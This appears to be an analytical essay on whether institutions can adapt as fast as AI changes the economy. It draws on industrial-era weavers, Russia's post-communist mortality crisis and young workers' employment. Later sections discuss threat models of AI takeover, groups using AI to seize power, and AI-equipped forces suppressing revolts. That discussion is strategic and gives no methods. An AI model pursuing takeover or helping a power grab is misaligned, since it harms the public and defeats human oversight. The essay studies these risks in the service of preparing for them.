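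Electric power is one of the main precedents for technology changing faster than institutions can. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they had rearranged whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers, and better dynamos would not have made those changes much faster.

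Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep doing so.

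Adoption figures from 2023 to 2025 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Their sequel, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. A company can offer a new tool to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they take much longer to change how they work. But these figures describe weaker systems than those of late 2026, and adoption could speed up if AI agents can take over whole tasks without anyone redesigning the work around them.

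Averages also hide the fastest adopters. AI companies can use their own models immediately because they need few outside approvals, and METR's assessment suggests that this is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. They still expect obstacles outside the technology to limit what it can do, because a better design does not remove them.

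Some dangers do not require wide adoption. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about new weapons and about a small group using AI to seize power, and either could happen while most firms barely use AI. Average adoption is good evidence about productivity and about how soon many people might lose their jobs, but weak evidence about these dangers. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it continuous with past technologies. The writer also warns against slowing down defensive uses of AI while adversaries speed up their attacks, which would be another case of unequal speeds, this time between defenders and attackers.

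Ogburn and his modern successors agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions are slow. They disagree about the effects of that slowness, which depend largely on whether a technology needs an institution's permission. A new drug cannot reach most patients until a regulator approves it, so a slow regulator keeps both its benefits and its dangers from them. Factory owners in 1870 did not need a new compensation law before they installed their machines, so a slow legislature left workers unprotected.

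An AI diagnostic device needs approval much as a drug does, whereas a company can release a chatbot to the public and learn about its effects later. Narayanan and Kapoor say the spread of AI companions, and some of the mental harm linked to flattering chatbots, surprised most observers. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes judging whether AI breaks with the past partly by whether labour markets, education and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. A single answer for all of society could mislead, because hospitals might cope well while schools did not.

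### Whether AI can speed up institutions too

If AI sped up institutions as much as it sped up technology, the compressed century would be much less dangerous. Some of this speedup is plausible, since AI could summarise evidence, draft rules and look for loopholes in them before they take effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, and they want governments to start now on removing bureaucratic obstacles to using them. But they doubt that this will be enough, because people still have to understand and agree to what the advisers propose, and many institutions work to fixed schedules.

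The time AI can save in lawmaking is limited by the steps it doesn't speed up. Suppose a law takes 40 months, with 15 spent on analysis and drafting and 25 on consultation, votes and time for companies to prepare. If AI made the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the law would still take 26.5 months. Lawmakers could shorten the other 25 months only by giving something up, such as the chance for affected people to object.

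Faster tools can also create more work. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal services, where competition turns productivity gains into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read. They also point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious. The institution has been unable to adopt the better technology available to it.

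Financial markets offer a more hopeful precedent. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, too quickly for regulators to meet and act. Automated trading probably played a part. About five weeks later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved new circuit breakers, which paused trading in a large company's shares if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite such curbs as an example of how regulators can respond to new dangers. The regulators decided in advance what should happen and left computers to carry it out, so they did not have to think any faster themselves. This works only when people can specify the trigger beforehand, which is much easier for a falling share price than for an AI system that has become too dangerous to run.

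## What people lose on the way to a better state

American workers went without accident compensation for half a century, and so suffered a loss from industrialisation that their grandchildren did not. How much such losses should count against a transition depends on how large they were and whether anyone could have prevented them. Historians still disagree about the basic figures even for British industrialisation, the most closely studied case.

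Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared what British workers produced with what their wages could buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by only 12 per cent, a lag that spanned many people's whole working lives. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. The lag was worst between 1800 and 1830, when real wages did not grow.

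Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated Allen's calculation and got 39 per cent growth in output per worker instead of 46. He also showed how much estimates of real earnings growth depend on the choice of wage and price data.

| Source of the estimate | Rise in real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
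| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, earnings grew faster than output per worker over the period as a whole. Allen replies that parts of Clark's price index are worse than the matching parts of the index it replaced, and that even Clark's figures show wage growth pausing for a time. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's more optimistic series and uses Allen's.

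Crafts disagrees with Allen about who received the gains. Allen calculated that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the mid-nineteenth, while the share going to profits doubled. Crafts points out that what a wage buys differs from what it costs an employer. Cloth was becoming much cheaper and food was not, so a mill owner could pay out a steady share of his mill's earnings in wages that bought little more bread. Crafts measures wages against the prices of everything Britain produced and finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. If Crafts is right, the period is a poor precedent for the fear that AI will shift income from workers to owners. But workers' living standards improved just as slowly on either account, with real earnings up by about 12 per cent by 1820, after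 fifty years of famous inventions.

Crafts thinks even this was a good result by earlier standards. The population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year, and he estimates that before industrialisation such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

Wages also don't measure living conditions in the new towns. Life expectancy at birth in 1811–20 was 32.5 years in large towns and 43.3 in the countryside, according to figures in the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*. Fifty years later it was 33 in the towns and 46.5 in the countryside. Because people kept moving to the towns, the average for England and Wales stayed at about 41 for half a century, even though output per worker grew a great deal.

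### The handloom weavers

The average wage does not show how much the worst-hit workers lost. In the 1780s, spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful in Britain, and merchants needed far more weavers to turn it into cloth. Most weavers worked at home on handlooms. Allen (2017) estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that in the best years they earned two or three times as much as a labourer. He argues that these high wages helped destroy the trade, because they made it profitable to build even crude power looms.

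| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 71% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 100% |

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that a handloom weaver earned about 240 old pence a week in 1806 and 99 in 1820, while factory workers' pay stayed at around 120. Prices rose slightly over the same period, so weavers' real wages more than halved. An 1835 parliamentary committee found that a weaver's weekly income could buy an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800, but only 103 by the early 1820s.

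Acemoglu and Johnson mainly blame the power loom for the fall in weavers' wages, but in 1820, when wages had already collapsed, power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. Weaving was easy to learn, and 56,000 more people were doing it than in 1806, which must have pushed pay down too. Soldiers returning from the Napoleonic Wars to look for work probably pushed it down further. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered. The size of the loss also depends on the starting date, because earlier machines had raised weavers' wages by 1806. But weavers lost heavily even compared with the time before that boom. In about 1770, weavers and building labourers earned similar amounts. By the middle of the nineteenth century, building labourers earned three or four times as much as the remaining weavers.

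Some weavers stayed in the trade because they hated factory discipline, but most had few alternatives. The weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and they preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less. A generation earlier, many people who lost their work to spinning machines had been able to take up weaving. The economist David Ricardo seems to have generalised from that experience when he told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

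Parliament took away old protections before it created new ones. It rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers in 1808, and in 1813 it repealed the Elizabethan law that let magistrates set wages. Unions were illegal until 1824, and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. In the Peterloo Massacre of August 1819, cavalry charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people, many of them weavers, who had gathered in Manchester to demand political reform.

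Effective factory laws came later. According to UK Parliament, the early ones had no enforcement procedures. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week. According to the Peel Web, a history site, the government appointed four paid inspectors to enforce it. Many employers still found ways around the rules. An Act of 1844 made employers fence off dangerous machinery, and another in 1847 set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers. These factory laws did not help men who wove at home.

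Weavers could apply for poor relief, but an 1834 law was meant to make it so unpleasant that only the desperate would ask for it. The law was intended to replace payments to able-bodied people with places in workhouses, although many northern towns kept paying people in their own homes. In Scotland, where poor relief was more limited, *The Industrial Revolution* records that the upper classes gave generously to relief funds for weavers in 1819 and 1826. Such funds could get a family through a bad winter, but they could not replace the living that weavers were losing as their trade disappeared.

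### Deaths after the fall of communism

The end of communism in Europe caused a much faster disruption, and in some countries a deadlier one. Russia's output fell by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998 and took until around 2007 to recover. Poland's fell by less than a fifth and was back above its 1989 level by about 1996. Male life expectancy in Russia fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. In Poland it dipped slightly and then rose, and in the Czech Republic it rose by almost two years over the same period.

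*Russian mortality trends for 1991–2001* (Men et al., 2003) estimates that Russia had 2.5 to 3 million more adult deaths between 1992 and 2001 than it would have had at 1991 death rates. Most of the additional deaths were among working-age men, and the main causes were heart disease, alcohol and violence.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the speed of privatisation contributed to the rise in deaths. In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (2009), Stuckler, King and McKee compared the death rates of men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it moved at least a quarter of its large state firms into private hands within two years. After adjusting for other reforms and changes in income, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in male mortality (95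 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7). They suggested unemployment as one of the causes. In countries where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to a social organisation such as a union, church or sports club, the association was no longer statistically significant. That might explain why deaths did not rise in the Czech Republic, even though it had given away much of its industry through vouchers.

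Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist mortality?*, reanalysed the data and found that the link between mass privatisation and higher mortality did not hold up when they recalculated which countries counted as mass privatisers, allowed a short delay before the policy could affect deaths, or let each country have its own mortality trend. They also found no sign that mortality had risen more in the Russian regions that privatised more. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence because there were only about two dozen countries and each changed many policies at once.

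The later PrivMort project avoided this problem by comparing towns within Russia. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns in post-Soviet Russia* (Azarova et al., 2017) matched ten towns whose main employer was privatised quickly with ten similar towns where privatisation was slow. Interviewers asked almost 14,000 residents when their parents, siblings and male partners had died, and how those relatives had lived. Mortality among working-age men was 13 per cent higher in the fast-privatising towns (95 per cent confidence interval: 1 to 26 per cent).

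This design is stronger, because men in all twenty towns lived through the same inflation and the same national policies. But towns were not randomly assigned to fast or slow privatisation, relatives were recalling events from two decades earlier, and the true difference could be close to zero. Even a 13 per cent difference would account for only part of the crisis, since Russia's age-adjusted death rate rose by about a third between 1990 and 1994. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, attribute a large share of the rise to the end of the anti-alcohol campaign, which had kept many heavy drinkers alive in the late 1980s. This evidence suggests that rapid privatisation probably caused deaths in the towns that depended on one employer, but was not the main cause of the national crisis.

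This transition happened because governments changed who owned firms and how prices were set, not because of a new technology. Output also collapsed, whereas AI is more likely to raise it, which would leave more money to help people who lose out. The 13 per cent figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people AI might harm.

Losing a job can shorten a person's life even in a rich country, and this finding carries over to technological transitions. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed experienced male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. In the year after the layoffs, their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected, and twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 per cent higher.

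An employer may provide much more than wages. Soviet factories ran housing, clinics and nurseries, and when the factories ran out of money, town governments often weren't ready to take over these services. Poland had more support in place. It paid unemployment benefits from the start of its reforms, and it let so many people retire early or on disability pensions that its pension spending roughly doubled as a share of the economy. This was expensive, and nobody can say how many lives it saved. An American whose health insurance comes with her job could face a smaller version of the Russian problem if AI replaced her, because she could lose her coverage as well as her wages.

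### Young workers and AI

AI's measured effects on employment are far smaller than either of these upheavals. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses records from the payroll company ADP to track employment in jobs with different exposure to AI. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. In their August 2026 update, the economists found no widespread displacement, but they found that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

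The 19 per cent figure is a relative gap, not the share of young workers in these jobs who have been dismissed. The gap can widen because firms hire fewer beginners or because other occupations grow.

AI may also not be the only cause. Jobs that language models can do usually involve a computer, so people can often do them from home. Beginners learn less when their experienced colleagues are elsewhere, so employers may have become less willing to train them. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found in 2025 that the gap remained when they left out occupations suited to remote work, leaving exposed jobs that people have to do on site, such as bank teller. This counts against remote work as the only explanation, but remote work could still account for part of the gap, as could higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom during the pandemic.

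Starting work in a poor job market can lower people's earnings for years, even if the market later improves. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession earned about 9 per cent less at first and took about ten years to catch up. Today's young workers might do better if AI creates new entry-level jobs, or worse if the old ones do not come back.

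### When people resist

The losses in these cases fell on fairly small groups, while the gains were spread widely. Almost every household in Britain saved a little on cotton cloth, but the weavers lost more than half their income. A group with that much to lose has a strong reason to organise, and its resistance can change the transition.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts in which AI slowly takes over the economy and government while the public looks on. He argues that people respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring down a sound bank, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, he thinks that whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whom the public blames. People who share a belief then organise and make demands. Those whose income depends on AI defend it, those who have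 lost work or status oppose it, and their conflict changes how governments and companies use the technology.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI. It could come before AI reaches any dramatic level of capability, because people also react to what they expect. An early reaction of this kind was the July 2026 open letter in which AI company employees asked for ways to slow systems that did not yet exist.

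History supports the first half of this argument well. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. History also suggests that resistance fades when displaced workers find comparable work. Acemoglu and Johnson cite the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who noted that attacks on spinning machines stopped after 1779, when the growing trade had absorbed the displaced workers. The weavers found no comparable work and kept protesting for decades. Jedlička likewise expects open conflict mainly where governments fail to share the gains or protect some roles for people.

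It is less certain whether resistance changes the outcome. Parliament responded to the Luddites by making machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway. Polish voters had more influence when they returned the former communists to power in 1993. The new government slowed mass privatisation but did not reverse the market reforms. Jedlička notes that many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals who may organise better than weavers could, and Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after their strike in 2023. But a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), one of the forecasts that Jedlička criticises, predicts that AI-equipped security forces will be able to contain a revolt. Jedlička gives no probabilities and accepts that nobody can predict when an upheaval will happen.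 His argument is a good reason to include conflict in plans for AI, but it does not show that conflict would stop a harmful transition.

### Who could have been compensated, and when

The long-run gains of industrialisation came too late for most of the people who had lost from it, though many people would say those gains justified the losses. A weaver who was 30 in 1810 would have been 60, if he lived that long, when average wages began to rise steadily.

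Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no compensation is paid. This test, known as the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, can justify industrialising without justifying the decision to leave the weavers uncompensated, because Britain could have industrialised and compensated them.

In 1820, a weaver earned 25 pence a week less than a cotton factory worker. By a rough calculation, making up that difference for all 240,000 weavers would have cost about £1.3 million a year, well under 1 per cent of national income, and restoring their 1806 wages would have cost about £7.3 million, or up to 3 per cent. Parliament was willing to pay such sums to people with more influence. When it abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it granted £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The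 £20 million would have covered the smaller payment to the weavers for fifteen years.

Allen's model raises a serious objection to sharing the gains more widely. In the model, property owners' savings fund the new machines, mills and towns. He concludes that wages could not have kept pace with output, because income first had to shift to people who would invest it. But this argument concerns wages across the whole economy, and a payment to one trade would have cost far less. Wages also barely lag in his simulations when the population does not grow, so machines alone did not make the pause unavoidable. Parliament could have helped without any new payment by repealing the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive, before 1846. Allen treats these laws as incidental to the average wage, but they mattered to a weaver who spent most of his income on food.

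Acemoglu and Johnson also think that employers and inventors had more choice than the objection implies. Earlier machines had mostly replaced people, but after about 1850 railways and heavy industry created many new jobs, while workers were gaining the vote and the right to bargain. It is hard to know whether inventors could have created these jobs sooner, since much of the work depended on technologies that did not exist in 1820.

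Compensation would have had practical problems too. A payment to anyone who wove by hand would have attracted even more people to a dying trade. Parliament could have avoided this by paying only people who were already weaving on some past date, say 1815, and letting them keep the money if they found other work. But that would have required a register of weavers before the payments began, and Parliament had none.

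The time available to help people differs greatly between cases. The weavers' decline lasted for decades, so even a slow legislature could have acted while most of them were alive. In Russia, life expectancy hit its low point within three years of the Soviet collapse, so a programme that took five years to set up would have come too late for many of those who died. Governments can move large numbers of workers quickly when they prepare, as the United States did when it returned to a peacetime economy after 1945.

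The people harmed by AI may be harder to identify. Unemployment insurance usually pays people who have lost a job, so a graduate whom no firm ever hired may receive nothing. A government can't easily single her out, because nobody knows which applicants would have found work without AI. Support for all young people who are looking for work would reach her, but it would also pay many whom AI had not harmed. Compensation may also be hard to fund. If a country's call centres close because foreign firms buy an American AI service instead, most of the profits arise where that country's government cannot tax them.

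## Which preparations cannot be left until later

A register of weavers would have helped Parliament only if somebody had started it before the payments were due. Other preparations become easier with time. An astronomer who spent 1950 calculating orbits by hand did work that a computer could do in minutes twenty years later. Before spending money or effort on a preparation, it is therefore worth asking what would be lost by waiting.

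People who expect superintelligence soon have a strong argument for putting off nearly everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* states it before replying to it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tools and knowledge improve, so most problems will be easier to solve later.
2. Superintelligence will be either misaligned or aligned.
3. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and all other preparation will have been wasted.
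4. If it is aligned, it will solve the remaining problems better than people could now.
5. So only alignment deserves work today.

Someone can accept this argument and still think the other problems are enormously important. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept it for many problems, including drug discovery. If AI will soon find promising drugs much faster than people can, a chemist who searches by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives.

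The second premise leaves out a middle case. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a world in which developers keep fairly well-behaved AI under control but never fully solve alignment, so they can't trust the systems clever enough to help with the hardest problems. In that world, other preparation is not wasted, but developers never get the help they expected from AI.

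The fourth premise assumes that people will act on a solution once they have one. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* gives the counterexample of factory farming. The essay says that almost all moral philosophers agree factory farming is wrong, yet it persists. Writers at Forethought also expect that AI advice will not bring everyone to the same moral views, even in the long run.

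Alignment may be deferrable too, although the conclusion treats it as the one task that cannot wait. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which claims that AI companies plan to hand alignment to AI. In the weaker version of the plan, AI only helps people understand whether another system is aligned, while in the stronger version it does all the alignment work. If the book is right, developers are already deferring part of it.

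### Problems that arrive before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse's simplest reply is that some problems will arrive before AI can solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take control of a country. A later superintelligence could not restore the old balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will probably become a danger before AI seizing power for itself does, since a takeover is easier with help from people who already hold some power.

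This reply depends on a guess about the order of events. AI that can plan a coup might arrive at about the same time as AI that can detect one, and governments can usually afford more of it than plotters can. Any gap between the two could also be short. *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes MacAskill's guess that once AI fully automates AI research, each year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. If the remedy needed two more years of ordinary progress than the problem did, society would be exposed for about five to eight months, which is long enough for a coup but too short for most legislatures to respond.

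Sometimes people can postpone the problem instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems without wide approval, which would leave time to consult superintelligence about how to share out those systems. Probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach the nearest ten star systems in around a decade, and a rival who set off later could not catch them. So people who want to leave this decision to superintelligence would still have to act early to stop someone else from making it first.

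Enforcing the ban could be difficult, since the payload needed to start a settlement might in principle weigh only about ten grams. But accelerating even that much to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes more energy than a one-megaton bomb releases, and using that much energy would be hard to hide.

### Precedents and slow procedures

Another reply is that rules made now may still apply when the stakes are much higher. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted nearly sixty years with little change. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027. They worry that whoever first builds industry in space could come to dominate everyone else without attacking anyone, because less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. They cite Russia as a precedent, since it used better weapons and other advantages to expand its territory 50-fold between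 the mid-1500s and 1900, and still benefits from the land.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty may have lasted because nobody could yet make money by breaking it. An early rule is also of little use if the countries most able to break it have not accepted it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further than the 1967 treaty and declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own what they extract from asteroids.

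Treaties, like laws, can take years even when they are drafted quickly. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took from 1973 to 1982 to negotiate and came into force only in 1994, mainly because governments disagreed over its terms and were slow to ratify it.

The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 suggests that early work can be valuable even if it produces no treaty at the time. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text in less than two weeks that July, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments can move faster when they are frightened, but these negotiators had also been discussing a ban since 1958, so they already knew the options and one another's objections.

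People take time to train and appoint too. If people remain in charge after superintelligence arrives, they will need background knowledge that they may not have time to acquire during the transition. They may also have taken office years earlier. For example, the winner of the November 2028 American presidential election is due to stay in office until January 2033. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want to help responsible people into powerful positions now. This is hard to do, because voters disagree about who is responsible and ambitious people all claim to be. Limits on an office are safer in this respect because they apply to whoever holds it.

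AI researchers could soon lose the influence they have now. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a union of computer scientists who would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed agreed red lines. The employees who signed the July 2026 open letter still have that leverage, but they would lose most of it if AI could do their jobs, and could lose it sooner if enough of their colleagues were willing to replace them.

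### A bargain before anyone has won

Some agreements between rivals are possible only while nobody knows which of them will win. The United States and China, for example, could promise that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should prefer this to a race, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of all of them.

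That depends on how a country values resources. If twice as much is always twice as good, the two options are tied, with an expected value of 0.20 each. But extra resources may matter less to a country that already has plenty. Suppose value rises with the square root of a country's share, so four times as much is only twice as good. The sure share is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is still worth 0.20.

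If each country again values a share at its square root, the weaker country, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, would accept any sure share above 4 per cent, because √0.04 = 0.2. Its rival, with an 80 per cent chance, would accept anything above 64 per cent. Every split that gives the weaker country between 4 and 36 per cent therefore makes both better off than racing.

The square root represents only mild caution. Economists measure caution by an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0.5 in this example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that people's index is usually above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. More cautious countries would accept a wider range of splits.

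These indices describe how people feel about their own wealth, but governments also care about being stronger than their rivals. If value rose with the square of a country's share, as it might for a government that wanted dominance, a sure 20 per cent would be worth only 0.04, while a 20 per cent chance of the whole would still be worth 0.20. Optimism could also prevent a deal. Suppose both countries value a share at its square root, but the leader thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning while its rival puts its own chance at 50 per cent. The leader would demand at least 81 per cent and the rival at least 25 per cent, a total of 106 per cent, so no split could satisfy both.

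A harder problem is whether the winner would keep its promise, since it would no longer have a selfish reason to share. Take a deal that gives 80 per cent to the stronger country and 20 per cent to the weaker one, whoever wins. Let q be the chance that the other side would keep the deal if it won, and suppose that a betrayed loser gets nothing. If the weaker country means to keep its own word, the deal is worth this much to it:

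√0.2 · (0.2 + 0.8q)

This deal is better than the gamble if q is above about 31 per cent, though the stronger country would need q to be above about 47 per cent. If resources have linear value, any doubt makes the deal worse than the gamble. A country that plans to cheat loses nothing by signing, so a signature is weak evidence that it will honor the deal.

A wartime agreement between close allies is a discouraging precedent. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep collaborating fully on atomic energy after Japan's defeat. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing atomic information. Britain had to build its own bomb, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

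MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult. They hope that AI could help, for example through automated armies that verifiably cannot break a treaty. But that technology might not be ready until somebody has won.

The winner might also share because it still needed something from others. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a hopeful scenario in which whoever controls aligned AI declares a worldwide moratorium on building more of it, and shares the benefits partly to win other governments' support. Its author is unsure how likely this is. The winner would have less reason to keep sharing once it could enforce the moratorium without anybody's consent. An early bargain is therefore worth much more if it leaves the loser with some leverage, such as control of factories that the winner needs.

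### Who gets the help, and whether they use it

Even if superintelligence will eventually solve a problem, work done now can affect how soon. Researchers could collect the data that an AI system needs to learn a particular skill, or define the questions it should answer. At the pace MacAskill expects, getting help three months earlier would be like gaining nine to fifteen months at today's rate of progress. But work on a useful application may also speed up AI in general and bring the dangers forward.

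People can also influence who gets superintelligent advice and what kind of advice they get. A company might offer it only to its own leaders, or to almost anyone. An AI system might tell a politician how to serve her own interests, or it might refuse and challenge her opinions. Wide access makes it harder for a small group to dominate, but it also gives more people the means to do harm, so MacAskill and Moorhouse would still restrict dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons.

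Access to good AI advice does not ensure that officials will use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials can already consult impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for their loyalty or shared ideology. Years of experience with reliable AI tools might build trust, but officials who ignore unwelcome advice from people may well ignore it from AI too.

### Four questions for any preparation

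These replies can be turned into four questions about any proposed preparation:

1. Will the problem arrive before AI can help with it?
2. Will the opportunity to act disappear?
3. How long will the work take, even with AI's help?
4. Would later work replace whatever people do now?

A government has to consider the first three questions together. Suppose that excellent AI advice on treaties becomes available in 2032, that a treaty still takes four years to agree, and that large-scale asteroid mining begins in 2035. A government that waits for the advice will not have a treaty until 2036, a year after mining begins, even though the advice came three years before the mining.

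The table gives rough answers for four cases.

| Preparation | Problem before help? | Opportunity disappears? | Time needed | Replaced by later work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs | Yes, for people ill now | No | Years | Mostly |
| Rules for space resources | Probably not | Yes, once somebody has claimed them | Years or decades | Not after the first claims |
| Legal status of digital minds | Quite possibly | Partly | Years | Some of the research |
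| Limits on concentrated power | Probably | Yes | Years | No |

MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI might invent hundreds or thousands of new drugs, but that each would still need human trials and regulatory approval. Expanding the capacity to test drugs therefore cannot be left until later, although searching for new ones without AI perhaps can.

Nobody knows when rules for space resources will be needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest if-then commitments, such as restrictions that apply once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Countries might accept this more readily now, when none of them would have to give anything up, but they could still withdraw once the restrictions began to cost them money.

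Digital minds are a harder case because AI may be an unreliable adviser on its own status. Companies have a financial reason to train their systems to say that they are not sentient, whether or not that is true. Companies that own large numbers of AI workers will also have more to lose from giving them rights, much as slave owners had the most to lose from abolition in Britain. But granting permanent rights could be a mistake too. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, most political power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work for now is research into which rights would be desirable. They also propose minimum standards, such as requiring that sentient systems be able to refuse a task for good reasons.

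The case for acting early is strongest for limits on concentrated power. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, but people who later come close to doing so will resist new limits. This is a reason to set limits early, but it does not determine what they should be. For example, merging all advanced AI development into one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also put more power in fewer hands.

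### How much effort alignment should take

Some critics think alignment, or preventing superintelligence altogether, should still get nearly all the effort. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90 per cent and objected that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be aligned, even in principle. Moorhouse replied that even if one failure would ruin everything else, the best division of effort also depends on how likely that failure is and how much difference extra work would make.

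The value of preparing for a world in which people stay in control depends heavily on the risk of takeover. Such preparation has a 95 per cent chance of being useful if the risk is 5 per cent, but only a 10 per cent chance if the risk is 90 per cent. The critic, who puts the risk at 90 per cent, should therefore value this preparation about a tenth as much as someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent, and should value work against takeover 18 times as much. The critic might still support a little of this preparation if hardly anyone is doing it, since the first few people in a field often achieve more than the thousandth.

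MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he puts existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, which he called optimistic by current standards. He said that some people who put the risk of a catastrophic takeover at 70 per cent also support his agenda. But if alignment is impossible, more alignment research will not help either. The critic therefore wants an enforced global moratorium, which would need treaties and capable governments. Both take years to build.

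*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, last revised in March 2026, makes nearly the opposite objection. It accepts that the other problems matter but doubts that research can solve them within ten years, because some resemble philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in three centuries. It lists eight areas, including AI welfare and mass unemployment, and warns that failure in any one of them could be catastrophic. If research had an independent 50% chance of success in each area, the chance of succeeding in all eight would be 1 in 256.

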